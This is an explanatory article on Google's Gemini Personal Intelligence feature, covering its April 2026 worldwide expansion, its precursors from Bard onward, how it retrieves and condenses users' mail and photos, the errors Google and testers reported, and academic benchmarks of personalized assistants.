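# Google's worldwide expansion of Gemini Personal Intelligence in April 2026

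## What Personal Intelligence is, and what came before it (2023 to 2025)

On 14 April 2026 Google opened Personal Intelligence, an optional feature of its Gemini assistant, to paying subscribers in most of the world. It had previously been available only in the United States. The expansion excluded the European Economic Area (the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026), Google promised to release it to free users "in the next few weeks".

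Personal Intelligence lets Gemini tailor its answers using a person's data from other Google services, such as emails, photos and past searches. It stays off until the person turns it on. Without any personal data, an assistant can use only its training, the web and the request itself, so two people who ask the same question get much the same answer.

Google's example from the American launch in January was buying tyres. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the company's vice-president for the Gemini app, describes waiting in line at a tyre shop without knowing the right size for the family's 2019 Honda minivan. Woodward grants that any chatbot can look up the size, but one without personal data could have offered little more than the specifications for that minivan. Gemini had access to the family's photo library, found pictures of road trips to Oklahoma, and suggested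 one tyre for daily driving and another for all weathers, with ratings and prices for each. At the counter, Woodward also needed the number plate, which Gemini read from a photo. A search of Gmail helped identify the van's exact trim.

This anecdote comes from Google, but it illustrates both abilities the company claims for the feature. Gemini retrieved a particular detail, the plate number, which is either right or wrong. It also reasoned across sources to give the tyre advice. That advice relies on a guess, from holiday pictures, about how the family drives, and the guess could be wrong without anyone at the counter noticing.

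Google is well placed to offer this because it already holds the data. Fortune wrote on launch day that rivals might struggle to match the reach of Google's mail, search and photo services, although Microsoft had already connected its Copilot assistant to Gmail and Google Drive. Woodward argued that using data Google already holds also benefits privacy, because people do not have to send sensitive data anywhere new to get tailored answers.

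### Who can use it

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant on the web, Android and iOS. The language models behind it are also called Gemini, and Personal Intelligence works with any model that a user can pick in the app. Some parts of the app got the feature later than others. As of March 2026, Google did not yet offer it in spoken Live conversations, with image generation, or in Gems, which are versions of the assistant that users set up for one purpose. Google also uses the name Personal Intelligence for a similar feature in a separate product, AI Mode, which is the conversational form of Google Search. It announced a wider US release of both features in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026).

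Google sells three AI subscriptions, which from cheapest to most expensive are AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Each higher tier includes more use of Gemini and more storage, according to The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* (2026). The January launch reached only AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, while the April expansion included all three plans. Google promised that "free users", people with a personal Google account and no paid AI subscription, would get the feature next. Free users in the United States had been getting it since March.

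Personal Intelligence requires a personal Google account as well as a subscription. Google excludes accounts that an employer or school provides, and supervised accounts, which parents manage for their children. The name "Google Workspace" has two meanings here. It refers to the office services, including Gmail, Docs, Drive and Calendar, that businesses and schools buy from Google, and the Workspace accounts they provide cannot use Personal Intelligence. It is also the label in the Gemini settings for an individual's own Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which a person with a personal account can connect.

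Personal Intelligence, which can connect a user's mailbox to Gemini, is for adults only. The Gemini app itself is open to people with a personal or school account from the age of 13, or whatever age applies in their country, and to people with a work account from 18.

### The services it can draw on

Google's announcements usually name Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, but the settings cover more services. A user reaches these settings by opening the settings in Gemini, tapping Personal Intelligence and selecting Connected Apps, steps that Google repeated for its new audience in *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World*. In March 2026, a few weeks before the expansion, the Connected Apps page had four switches for personal data.

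| Switch | What it opens to Gemini |
|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Content in services such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive |
| Google Photos | Photos and videos, and what Google derives from them |
| Search services | Saved data from services such as Search, Maps and Shopping |
| YouTube | The person's YouTube History |

Each switch controls a whole group of services. Google mentions no separate controls for individual services in its instructions, so a person apparently cannot let Gemini consult the calendar but not the mail here.

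How much of Google Workspace Gemini used to personalize its answers in spring 2026 is less clear than the table suggests. Google's instructions for the Workspace connection also listed Docs, the Tasks to-do list and the Keep notebook among the services Gemini could search or edit on request. For personalized answers, however, they mentioned only Gmail content. Gemini could certainly access Calendar and Drive by then, but Google had not made clear whether it would draw on them unasked, as it did with Gmail.

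By April, the feature included Maps in a limited way. The "Search services" switch gave Gemini the data that a person had saved in Maps, Search and Shopping. In mid-April, Google used the same term for AI Mode with a longer list that added News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. AI Mode is a different product, so its list suggests but doesn't prove what the switch in the Gemini app covered. The Maps app itself did not use Personal Intelligence to answer questions. As late as July, Android Authority's *Google Maps is laying the groundwork for its smartest update yet* (2026) found only unfinished code for that in a test version of Maps. By then Google had added Contacts to the services that Gemini could draw on.

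Gemini can automatically use public information from Search, Flights, Hotels, Maps and YouTube, whatever the user's Connected Apps settings. It can therefore recommend a restaurant from Maps without using anything the user has saved there.

Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, also lists two sources outside the connected services: a user's past chats with Gemini and any standing instructions the user has written, such as a note about diet or work. Both are older than Personal Intelligence.

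### Earlier steps, 2023 to 2025

Google first linked its chatbot, then called Bard, to people's mail on 19 September 2023. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced "Extensions", available only in English, for Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube, and Google's flight and hotel searches. Someone planning a trip to the Grand Canyon could ask Bard to find the dates in Gmail that suited everyone, then look up flights, hotels and directions in the same conversation. Google promised not to show content from Gmail, Docs and Drive to human reviewers, or use it to train Bard or choose advertisements.

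Bard could already combine several services in 2023, but users had to direct it. In Pinsky's examples, the user tells Bard to look in Gmail, or to find a résumé "titled June 2023" in Drive. WIRED's *How to Use Google Bard to Find Your Stuff in Gmail* (2023) advised readers to specify a service by typing @gmail, @docs or @drive in the request, and to keep their expectations low. 9to5Google's *Bard Extensions let Google access your Gmail and Docs* (2023) likewise described Bard searching emails and documents for the specific information a user requested. Bard had no link to Google Photos or to a person's Search history, and Google did not present it as a way to infer someone's tastes from old emails.

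In November 2024 Google added "Saved info", where users could type in lasting preferences. 9to5Google (2025) gives the examples of a vegetarian who wants no meat recipes and a programmer who wants code in JavaScript. Gemini, as the chatbot was now called, could apply such a preference in every conversation, but only if the user had written it down.

On 13 February 2025, Gemini also began to draw on past conversations. Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Gemini could summarize an earlier chat or pick up a project where the user had left it. At first, the feature was available only to English-speaking subscribers to Gemini Advanced. (Gemini Advanced was the paid version at the time. Google retired the name in May 2025 and moved its features into AI Pro, according to *Viktig information* (2025), the Swedish edition of the Gemini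 release notes.) Users had to ask Gemini to recall an earlier conversation, and the feature covered only what they had already discussed with Gemini.

A month later, on 13 March 2025, Google released the closest ancestor of Personal Intelligence, an experiment that let Gemini use a person's Search history. Citron (2025) explained in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* that the model would check whether past searches could improve its answer to each request. A user who asked "Where should I go on vacation this summer?" did not have to mention those searches. The experiment was open to free and paying users in more than 45 languages, but not to anyone who was under 18, used a Workspace account, or was in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It resembled the 2026 feature in outline, including the gap in Europe, but it drew on only one Google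 service, with Photos and YouTube promised for "the coming months", and ran only when the user picked "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu.

On the same day, Google improved the older, task-based connections by starting to connect Calendar, Notes and Tasks to a reasoning model, which breaks a request into steps and checks its own progress. *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* (Citron, 2025) describes a single request that has Gemini look up a cookie recipe on YouTube, add the ingredients to a shopping list and find grocery stores that are still open. Google Photos was to follow within weeks for some adult users in the United States, who could then ask when their driving licence expired or have Gemini build an itinerary from pictures of a recent trip. Gemini became better at carrying out long instructions, but users still had to spell out what they wanted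 from each service.

The last step before Personal Intelligence came on 13 August 2025, when Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini could pick up preferences from past chats without being asked. A user who had often discussed a comic book might ask for a birthday theme "unique to me" and get a party built around a favourite character. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) noted that in February subscribers had to request each recall. Google turned the new setting on by default, whereas it leaves the connections to mail and photos off until the user chooses them. The memory covered only conversations, so Gemini could not use a hotel booking made by email to help plan a trip unless the user had mentioned it in a chat.

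### What changed in January 2026

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a technical paper that Google published with the launch, describes both the @Gmail tag and the use of past chats as falling short of "a fully personalized experience". It gives the example of a request for "a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel", which doesn't specify the city, dates or hotel, or mention Gmail. Gemini first searches recent emails for the trip. It then looks for related material, such as past restaurant reservations that show what the person likes, and can also consult photos, earlier chats, Search queries and YouTube history. It uses this material to list restaurants near the hotel. (Google calls selecting and condensing such material "context packing".) With the tools of 2023, the traveller would have had to tell Bard to find the booking in Gmail and then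 describe the food they liked.

The press described the change in similar terms. Fortune wrote that Gemini could already retrieve information from these services and could now reason across a user's data, but would do so only when it determined that personal data would be helpful. Android Authority wrote that the earlier Gemini could fetch an email or a photo but "didn't really think across them". Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) emphasized that the analysis was proactive. These launch-day reports relied on Google's announcement, so they confirm what the company said it had built but not how well it worked.

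Personal Intelligence was less new than the launch language implies, though the change was still substantial. Bard had already combined services, and in the March 2025 experiment the model determined whether to use a person's Search history. Personal Intelligence joined these two abilities and applied them to mail, photos, searches and viewing history together, without requiring the user to select a special mode. Users who typed @gmail knew which source Gemini would search, but with Personal Intelligence the software selects the sources and users depend on it to disclose them afterwards. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to do so.

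Users can still use the older method of typing @ and the name of a service to direct Gemini to it. People who had connected Gmail or Photos before January 2026 kept those connections for basic retrieval, but Google did not convert them into the new kind. When these people start to turn on Personal Intelligence, the old connections switch off and they have to choose again which services to connect.

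## January 2026: how Gemini finds and uses personal data

Language models process text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The request, the conversation so far and any personal data that Gemini has retrieved must all fit inside it. Gemini 3, the model family behind Personal Intelligence at its launch, had a context window of 1 million tokens. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that "by orders of magnitude".

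Google gave no figures for a typical account, so the numbers here are invented. Someone with 60,000 emails averaging 400 tokens has 24 million tokens of mail, 24 times what Gemini 3 could take in at once. The 30 emails most relevant to a request would come to 12,000 tokens, about 1% of that limit, but the software has to find them among the 60,000 before the model can write its answer.

Taken literally, Google's "orders of magnitude" means at least a hundred times the window, or 100 million tokens. At the same average length, that would be 250,000 emails, far more than in this example. Photos presumably make up much of the difference, but Google did not explain how it counts a photo in tokens.

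In spring 2026, Google gave AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers the full million-token window, AI Plus subscribers 128,000 tokens and free users 32,000. 9to5Google equates 32,000 tokens with about 50 pages of text, and a million with up to 1,500. The smaller windows began to affect Personal Intelligence when Google opened it to people without Pro or Ultra subscriptions, which it had required in January. The 12,000 tokens of selected mail in the illustration would fit into a free user's window but take up more than a third of it, leaving less room for a long conversation. Venkatachary discusses only the million-token window, so it is unclear whether Google selects less personal data for people on cheaper plans.

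### Context packing and the engine behind it

Google works around the context window's limit with context packing. The system selects and condenses personal data for each request and puts only that data in the window.

A Gemini model interprets the user's request and writes the answer. The "Personal Intelligence engine" retrieves material for the model from Gmail, Photos and the other services the user has connected. According to Venkatachary, Google built the engine to retrieve data from several sources at once. The paper's one diagram shows AI Mode in Search beside the Gemini app, although AI Mode did not yet have the feature. Google evidently planned to use one engine for both products.

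Press reports described context packing as a way of selecting data. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Personal Intelligence personalization tool for Gemini* (2026) said it uses only the personal data relevant to the prompt. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) described a system that picks the most relevant emails, images or searches and delivers them when needed. Both accounts are accurate, but they omit that the system also condenses the data. Venkatachary writes that the technique is used to "identify and synthesize" information, and in a passage about training mentions "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help to answer prompts. The model may therefore receive a summary instead of the original email, or a conclusion that the software has already drawn about the user, such as a preference for quiet hotels.

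### One request, step by step

Venkatachary only outlines how Gemini handles the paper's main example, the request for restaurants near the traveller's hotel. Published work on retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, suggests how Google probably handles the steps missing from the outline.

Gemini must first determine whether personal data would help. The words "my hotel" indicate that it would, while a question about the capital of Peru needs nothing personal. A request for a good novel is harder to judge, because a general answer would be reasonable but a personal one might be better. Google has not disclosed whether the main model or a smaller, faster program makes this determination. Google also tries to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks.

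If personal data would help, the model issues a tool call, which is a short, structured instruction that ordinary software carries out. The call might amount to "search this person's mail for hotel confirmations from the past three months". The software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model then either issues another call or starts answering.

Venkatachary lists four kinds of personal detail needed for the restaurant request: the hotel reservation, the flight's arrival time, past dining and places the user has saved. The paper does not explain how each is used. The reservation probably supplies the location and dates, a late arrival would rule out dinner on the first evening, and past dining and saved places probably indicate the traveller's tastes. Gemini could look for the hotel and old restaurant bookings at the same time, but it would need the hotel's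 address before it could look for restaurants nearby.

### Finding emails by meaning

A search for the word "restaurant" would miss an email that reads "Your table for two is confirmed". Dense retrieval avoids this problem by comparing meanings. An embedding model, a language model built for this purpose, converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query in the same way and looks for the stored lists closest to the query's list.

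A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If each list is an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For a query *q* and a document *d*, each with *n* numbers:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a result near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated.

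Suppose that the query "restaurants I might like" becomes the list (3, 4, 0), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and that the mailbox holds three emails:

| Email | List | Sum of products | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your table for two is confirmed" | (4, 3, 0) | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| Hotel confirmation | (0, 4, 3) | 0 + 16 + 0 = 16 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.64 |
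| Electricity bill | (0, 0, 5) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 |

The table booking comes first although it shares no words with the query. An email with the list (8, 6, 0) would also score 0.96, because its arrow points in the same direction as the booking's and the division cancels its greater length. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person could name.

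Venkatachary writes that the engine's retrieval builds on Google's research on search and dense retrieval, and gives as an example Gemini Embeddings, an embedding model that Google offers to developers. The engine therefore probably compares embeddings, but the paper does not name the model or mention cosine similarity. Large retrieval systems normally compute the embeddings of stored texts in advance, because converting 60,000 emails after the user submits a prompt would take far too long. Google probably does the same, though the paper does not address this.

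Dense retrieval would not be enough for the restaurant request. It ranks texts by topic, so last year's hotel confirmation would score nearly the same as next month's, and a cancellation notice might score only slightly lower. Embeddings are also poor at matching exact strings, such as booking codes. Designers of retrieval systems usually add keyword search and filters for date or sender, and often use another model to re-rank the best candidates. Google has decades of experience with all these methods and probably uses them here, though that is an inference. The errors Google disclosed at launch included confusion about dates, so whatever methods it uses do not always work.

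### From search results to an answer

A hotel confirmation typically includes cancellation terms, parking directions and an advertisement for the spa. To find restaurants nearby, the model needs only the hotel's name, address and the dates of the stay. If the software condensed each of the 30 emails in the earlier illustration from 400 tokens to 20, the total would fall from 12,000 tokens to 600. But the model cannot use anything the condensed version leaves out. If the room rate includes dinner and the summary omits that, Gemini will recommend restaurants for evenings when the traveller has already paid to eat at the hotel. Google does not say how much it condenses the emails, or whether the engine or the main model does the condensing.

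The model then has to interpret what it has received and combine it with public information about restaurants. A reservation proves only that someone booked a table, not that they chose the restaurant or enjoyed the meal. Venkatachary says Gemini 3 handles this kind of nuance better than earlier models, and mentions family relationships and aesthetic preferences, which emails seldom state outright. The paper includes no test results to support this claim.

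Gemini should name the sources it used. SiliconANGLE reported without qualification that it does, but Google does not promise this. If Gemini omits them, the user can ask. The user can also correct a mistake in the chat, as in Woodward's example, "Remember, I prefer window seats", or have Gemini answer again without personalization. Comparing the two answers is a rough test of what the personal data contributed.

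Named sources help users check what Gemini found, but are much less useful for noticing what it missed. A traveller who sees two old reservations cited can't tell that the search overlooked a third unless they remember it.

### Speed against depth

Each search and the reasoning that follows add to the wait. Venkatachary calls the balance between delay and quality "delicate" and says that general questions skip personalization and get a faster answer. For more personal questions, the user may see a "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence" indicator while Gemini retrieves the data and reasons about it. The indicator also lets users know, before they read the answer, that Gemini is consulting their data.

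Users who don't want to wait for Gemini to finish reasoning can press "Answer now" to get an immediate answer. Google added the button to the app that same month, and it appears when the user has chosen "Thinking" or "Pro" from the model menu.

Accounts differ on which model then writes the answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes a post by Woodward saying that the app answers "using the 3 Flash model", the faster of the two main Gemini 3 models. Bhatia, in *Gemini is rolling out a new button*, reported for Android Central that Gemini keeps the model the user selected. An older button, "Skip", had switched users to the fast model, and according to Bhatia they could confirm the change by checking the model in the answer's menu.

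The two accounts disagree only about "Pro". Google's *Release Notes* (2026) record that the "Thinking" option had run on Gemini 3 Flash, with more time to reason, since December 2025, so someone who chose "Thinking" would get 3 Flash according to both accounts. On "Pro", Woodward, who runs the app, is probably the better authority, because the label in the menu may simply repeat the user's selection.

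Neither account covers what happens to the personal data if a user presses the button before the searches have finished. Gemini might answer from what it has found so far or drop personalization. Either way, the answer to the restaurant request would be much worse if Gemini had not yet found the hotel's address.

### Photos and video

Google describes Personal Intelligence as working across text, photos and video. One common way to find a photo is to search stored text about it, such as the date, the place and any words visible in it. Another is to use an embedding model trained on pictures and text together, which gives the phrase "our minivan" and a photo of the minivan similar lists of numbers. Google has not disclosed which method the engine uses. The engine could draw on stored descriptions, since the Google Photos switch also covers what Google has derived from the images. It would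 still need a model that can process images to pick out a detail that no description includes.

Google was more cautious about including pictures in answers. Venkatachary writes that bringing up a specific photo, or generating a visual summary, carries "unique risks of inaccuracy", and that Google was still trying out both features with selected testers before a wider release. The caution makes sense because displaying a photo as the answer implies that Gemini has identified the person in it, whereas a written answer can include a caveat that the photo may show her sister.

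### The tyre shop as a demonstration

Google introduced all this to the public with the story of Woodward's minivan. The example works well because, for a single errand, Gemini retrieved information from Photos and Gmail and drew a conclusion about how the family drives. The ratings and prices presumably came from the web.

Tyre sizes can differ between trims of the same car, but in Woodward's account, Gemini suggests tyres before it helps to identify the trim at the counter. Woodward does not say whether Gemini then checked the size, though a wrong one would have been the most expensive mistake of the visit. Woodward also does not credit personal data with finding the size, although in Android Authority's retelling, Gemini got it from Google Photos.

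Woodward's other example, a family holiday in spring, is harder to assess. Gemini used past trips and interests found in Gmail and Photos to suggest an overnight train journey and particular board games to play on the way. Woodward calls its help with the holiday "exceptional", but these suggestions can't be checked the way a number plate can, and an assistant with no personal data might also have suggested a train and some board games. Both examples are successes, and Woodward does not report how often similar requests failed.

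### The missing measurements

Google published no accuracy figures for Personal Intelligence in January. Woodward wrote that the company had tested the feature "extensively to minimize mistakes" but had not eliminated them. Venkatachary described the kinds of mistakes but not how often they occur.

Researchers normally judge a retrieval system by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are retrieved. Suppose 40 of the 60,000 emails in the earlier example are relevant to a request, and the engine selects 30 emails, 24 of them relevant. Its precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/40, or 60%. Low precision fills the context window with irrelevant material and makes the model more likely to use a fact that doesn't belong in the answer. Low recall produces answers that look complete but leave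 out relevant information. Google must have figures like these, since it could hardly have tuned the engine without them.

Even if Gemini retrieves the right personal data, its answers may not be better. Google could test this by having people compare personalized and ordinary answers to the same request without knowing which is which. If Google ran such a test before the launch, it did not publish the result.

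The description of the architecture gives just as little detail. It omits how the engine ranks what it finds, how many items it passes on, how soon a new email becomes searchable, and what happens when two sources contradict each other. Outsiders cannot inspect any of this, so they can only test the system by asking it questions about their own lives that they can already answer and counting its mistakes.

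### The models that have run it since

Personal Intelligence has no model of its own. In late November, Google still said it worked with every model in the Gemini app's menu, so whenever Google changed the menu, it also changed which models interpreted people's mail and photos.

The dates up to July come from Google's release notes, and those for the autumn come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) and Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements, reproduces a Google post on who could use which model by early December.

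| Date | Change in the Gemini app |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash becomes the default, offered as "Fast" and "Thinking"; Gemini 3 Pro remains available as "Pro" |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro takes over the "Pro" option |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash arrives for everyone |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash arrives for everyone |
| 13 October 2026 | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers get Gemini 4 Argon |
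| 12 November 2026 | Google introduces Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast, cheaper model for everyday tasks |
| Early December 2026 | Everyone has Hydrogen; AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers also have Gemini 4 Neon; AI Ultra subscribers also have Gemini 4 Carbon |

People who got Personal Intelligence in the April expansion thus started with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A month later, Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default model for the Gemini app and AI Mode worldwide, as Google's *Gemini 3.5* announced. The table omits Gemini 3.7 Flash because Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agents, which does not establish that it ever ran in the Gemini app.

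In October free users lost the ability to choose a model and had only an option called "Auto", Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels*. At the same time Google gave everyone thinking levels, which set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. People could now choose between speed and depth beforehand, whereas "Answer now" had let them choose one answer at a time. By December only AI Ultra subscribers could use the strongest model, Carbon, so two people with identical mailboxes could get different answers because one of them paid more.

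A stronger model may search better and interpret the results more sensibly, but it cannot use an email that the engine fails to retrieve. The January paper describes the engine only as it worked with Gemini 3, so it is unclear how much Google has improved retrieval since. Error reports from the first months of 2026 are also about Gemini 3 and 3.1, which Google had replaced as its main models by the end of the year.

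## January to April 2026: the mistakes Google disclosed and testers found

Google published a list of known faults on the day it launched Personal Intelligence. Venkatachary names eight, each with at least one example, but says little about their causes, so the causes in this table are mostly inferred from how such systems work. Gemini makes errors of selection when it works from the wrong material or too little of it, and errors of inference when it draws a wrong conclusion from the right material. It can also rely on data that is out of date.

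| Failure | Google's example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalization | A trip to Australia becomes a tour of coffee shops | Selection |
| Incomplete information | A summary of last month covers only a fraction of it | Selection |
| Overlooked corrections | Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Selection |
| Another person's tastes | Gemini suggests heavy metal concerts because the user bought tickets for a brother | Inference |
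| Misread relationships | Gemini takes a mother for a grandmother | Inference |
| Confused dates | Gemini treats a future deadline as past | Inference |
| Receipts taken as completed events | Gemini recommends the sequel to a book the user returned | Stale data |
| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Stale data |

The groups overlap, but they help in judging the remedies. For example, a user can tell Gemini that it has misread an email, but this correction won't supply an email that Gemini never found.

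### Errors of selection

In over-personalization, which Google also calls "tunnel vision", Gemini uses a personal fact that is usually true but doesn't belong in the answer, or gives it too much prominence. Venkatachary gives two more examples. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks. In the other example, Gemini learns from an email that someone is a software engineer and starts to anchor its answers to that fact.

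These mistakes are often a matter of degree. The runner might well want running socks, and a coffee lover would probably welcome a café or two in Sydney. A filter that removed such facts would also remove much of the feature's value. Dense retrieval doesn't solve this, because a person's favourite cafés are fairly close in topic to a holiday plan, and the model still has to estimate how much they matter to the request.

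Gemini can give incomplete answers when a question depends on many emails. It can find a hotel booking from one, but a summary of last month requires dozens, and few of them will resemble the words "last month's activities". A search that returns only the closest matches will miss most of the relevant emails. Venkatachary also acknowledges that Gemini may draw inaccurate inferences from what it finds.

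Forgotten corrections look like another retrieval problem. Venkatachary writes that they often occur with more ambiguous prompts. A request for "somewhere nice on Friday" has little in common with a week-old remark about steak, so a search could easily miss the remark. The remark also doesn't rule out steak, since someone who doesn't *usually* eat it might want it on Friday.

### Errors of inference

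A receipt for concert tickets shows who paid, but not who likes the band. Woodward gives a similar example in which hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there because of their son. More data would make this error worse, because each new photo would look like further evidence that the user loves golf. A shared household YouTube account is even harder to interpret, because the viewing history may not show who watched what.

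Family relationships are difficult for Gemini to identify because people write for readers who already know how the family is related. If a user's mother writes about "Mum's birthday", she means the user's grandmother. Venkatachary attributes Gemini's mistakes to ambiguous text like this, and says it may also label a sibling as a friend.

In Google's example of confused dates, Gemini wrongly reports that the application deadline in an email about a graduate programme has passed. Venkatachary says timing is a known problem for AI models in general, and that personal history makes it more complex. Gemini can't work out a deadline of "next Friday" without the date the email was sent, and context packing could drop that date when it condenses the email.

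### Data that has gone out of date

Software that looks for repeated patterns will find a marriage more easily than a divorce, because years of anniversary bookings remain in the mailbox, while there may be no email plainly saying the couple divorced. The same applies to a death in the family, which Google also mentions.

Receipts go out of date faster. Venkatachary writes that the model "often" treats a transaction record as a completed action. The paper gives no better indication of how common any of the eight faults is. Some of these mistakes look avoidable. If the user cancelled a reservation by email, Gemini could search for a cancellation before relying on the confirmation. But if the user returned a book at the counter, there may be no record in Gmail, and then only the user can tell Gemini about the return.

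### What testers found

About a week after the launch, The Verge published Johnson's review, *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*. Johnson found that Gemini guessed interests well but was unreliable about places. Its book recommendations were "annoyingly spot-on". When asked about a troublesome lawn, Gemini suggested native plants, added reminders to the calendar and made a shopping list in Keep.

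Johnson also asked for less familiar neighbourhoods to visit for photographs and coffee. Gemini left out Ballard, a part of Seattle, after inferring from personal data that Johnson had once lived there. The neighbourhood suggestions were solid, but the details of places within them were often wrong. Gemini put a restaurant in the wrong neighbourhood, directed Johnson to a café that did not exist in the building it named, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps listed as closed. When Johnson asked for cycling routes, Gemini provided a link to a route supposedly created in Google Maps, but the link opened different directions.

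None of these errors is on Google's list. They concern public facts, and Gemini could have made them without any connected apps. They still made the feature less useful to Johnson, who found that checking the details began to feel like more work than the answers were worth.

*I tested Google's new Personal Intelligence* (Tremendous, 2026), an angel investor's blog post from 2 April, describes a failure with the personal data itself. The investor asked for the flight number of a trip to Tokyo later that month. Gemini said the flight was with Japan Airlines to Narita, but it was with United to Haneda. Gemini may have retrieved the wrong email, or found none and made a plausible guess, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

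Two other requests in the same test went well. Gemini found a photo from a family visit to Kentucky, after asking the author to connect Google Photos and pick out their own face. It also listed the company founders the author had emailed most a year earlier, in about 30 seconds instead of an estimated half-hour. Tremendous gave this an A+, but the author had forgotten most of the people on the list and so would have had trouble noticing if someone was missing.

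*I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, an undated Tom's Guide article by Amanda Caswell, describes a clear case of over-personalization. When Caswell asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini brought up a book fair Caswell was due to attend in September as a reason to save time on cooking. Caswell writes that such intrusions occurred "nearly every time", but gives no count and quotes the answers only approximately.

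Answers on Caswell's personal account improved almost at once when Caswell turned Personal Intelligence off. Caswell's work account, which did not use the feature, also gave cleaner answers, but this is weaker evidence because the two accounts had different histories. Caswell traces the intrusions to earlier chats with Gemini rather than to mail or photos, so disconnecting Gmail alone would probably not have stopped them.

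### Measurements of personalized assistants

Three testers with a few requests each can't establish an error rate. The academic studies below have larger samples, but none tested Personal Intelligence. Most tested Gemini models, either with other companies' retrieval software or with none.

In *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) tested models without retrieval. They used AI to create 100 fictional people, each with a log of messages and calendar entries that revealed facts only indirectly, for instance through a trip to the pharmacy instead of the name of an illness. They then asked several models 4,810 questions, giving each model the whole log so that a missed search result couldn't cause a failure.

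One of the models was Gemini 3 Flash, the default in the Gemini app at the time of the April expansion. The researchers ran every question three times and gave partial credit for incomplete answers.

| Task for Gemini 3 Flash | Average score | Full marks in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in one source | 89% | 73% |
| Combine messages and calendar | 75% | 40% |
| Track how a situation has changed | 51% | 6% |

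Better retrieval alone would therefore not fix the errors of inference and stale data on Google's list. In 81% of the failures on changed circumstances that Brown and colleagues analysed, models left out a required fact about the present. In only 10% did they infer something false. The team also added messages that resembled the hidden facts but clearly concerned someone else, and these barely affected accuracy. Models can apparently handle another person's data when the text makes clear whose it is, but a receipt for a brother's concert ticket doesn't make that clear.

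*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests selection with 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. Many of the questions call for no personalization. The researchers tested six language models, each without memory of the user and then with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%.

On questions unrelated to the user's interests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 69 with simple retrieval and 26 with the worst of the more elaborate memory systems. Some decline was almost inevitable, because a model without memory has nothing personal to misuse, but this one was very large. Hu and colleagues found two causes. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant, and the models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Either problem could lead an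 assistant to fill an itinerary for Australia with coffee shops. Re-ranking, filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made useful personalization worse.

These results apply only indirectly to Google's product, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is older than any model that has run Personal Intelligence and Google built its own retrieval engine. But the problem is not limited to one model. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether 18 models kept memories from one area of life out of unrelated answers, and found a median failure rate of 53%. Models that used helpful memories well were not reliably better at keeping unrelated ones out.

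Hu and colleagues found that systems that summarized the user's data did worse than simple retrieval, which may count against context packing, but the results in *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) were more complicated. The team, from Meta and two American universities, built 200 artificial users from more than a million anonymized social media interactions. It gave each model either a user's full history, about 400,000 tokens long, or short notes that the model had written from that history.

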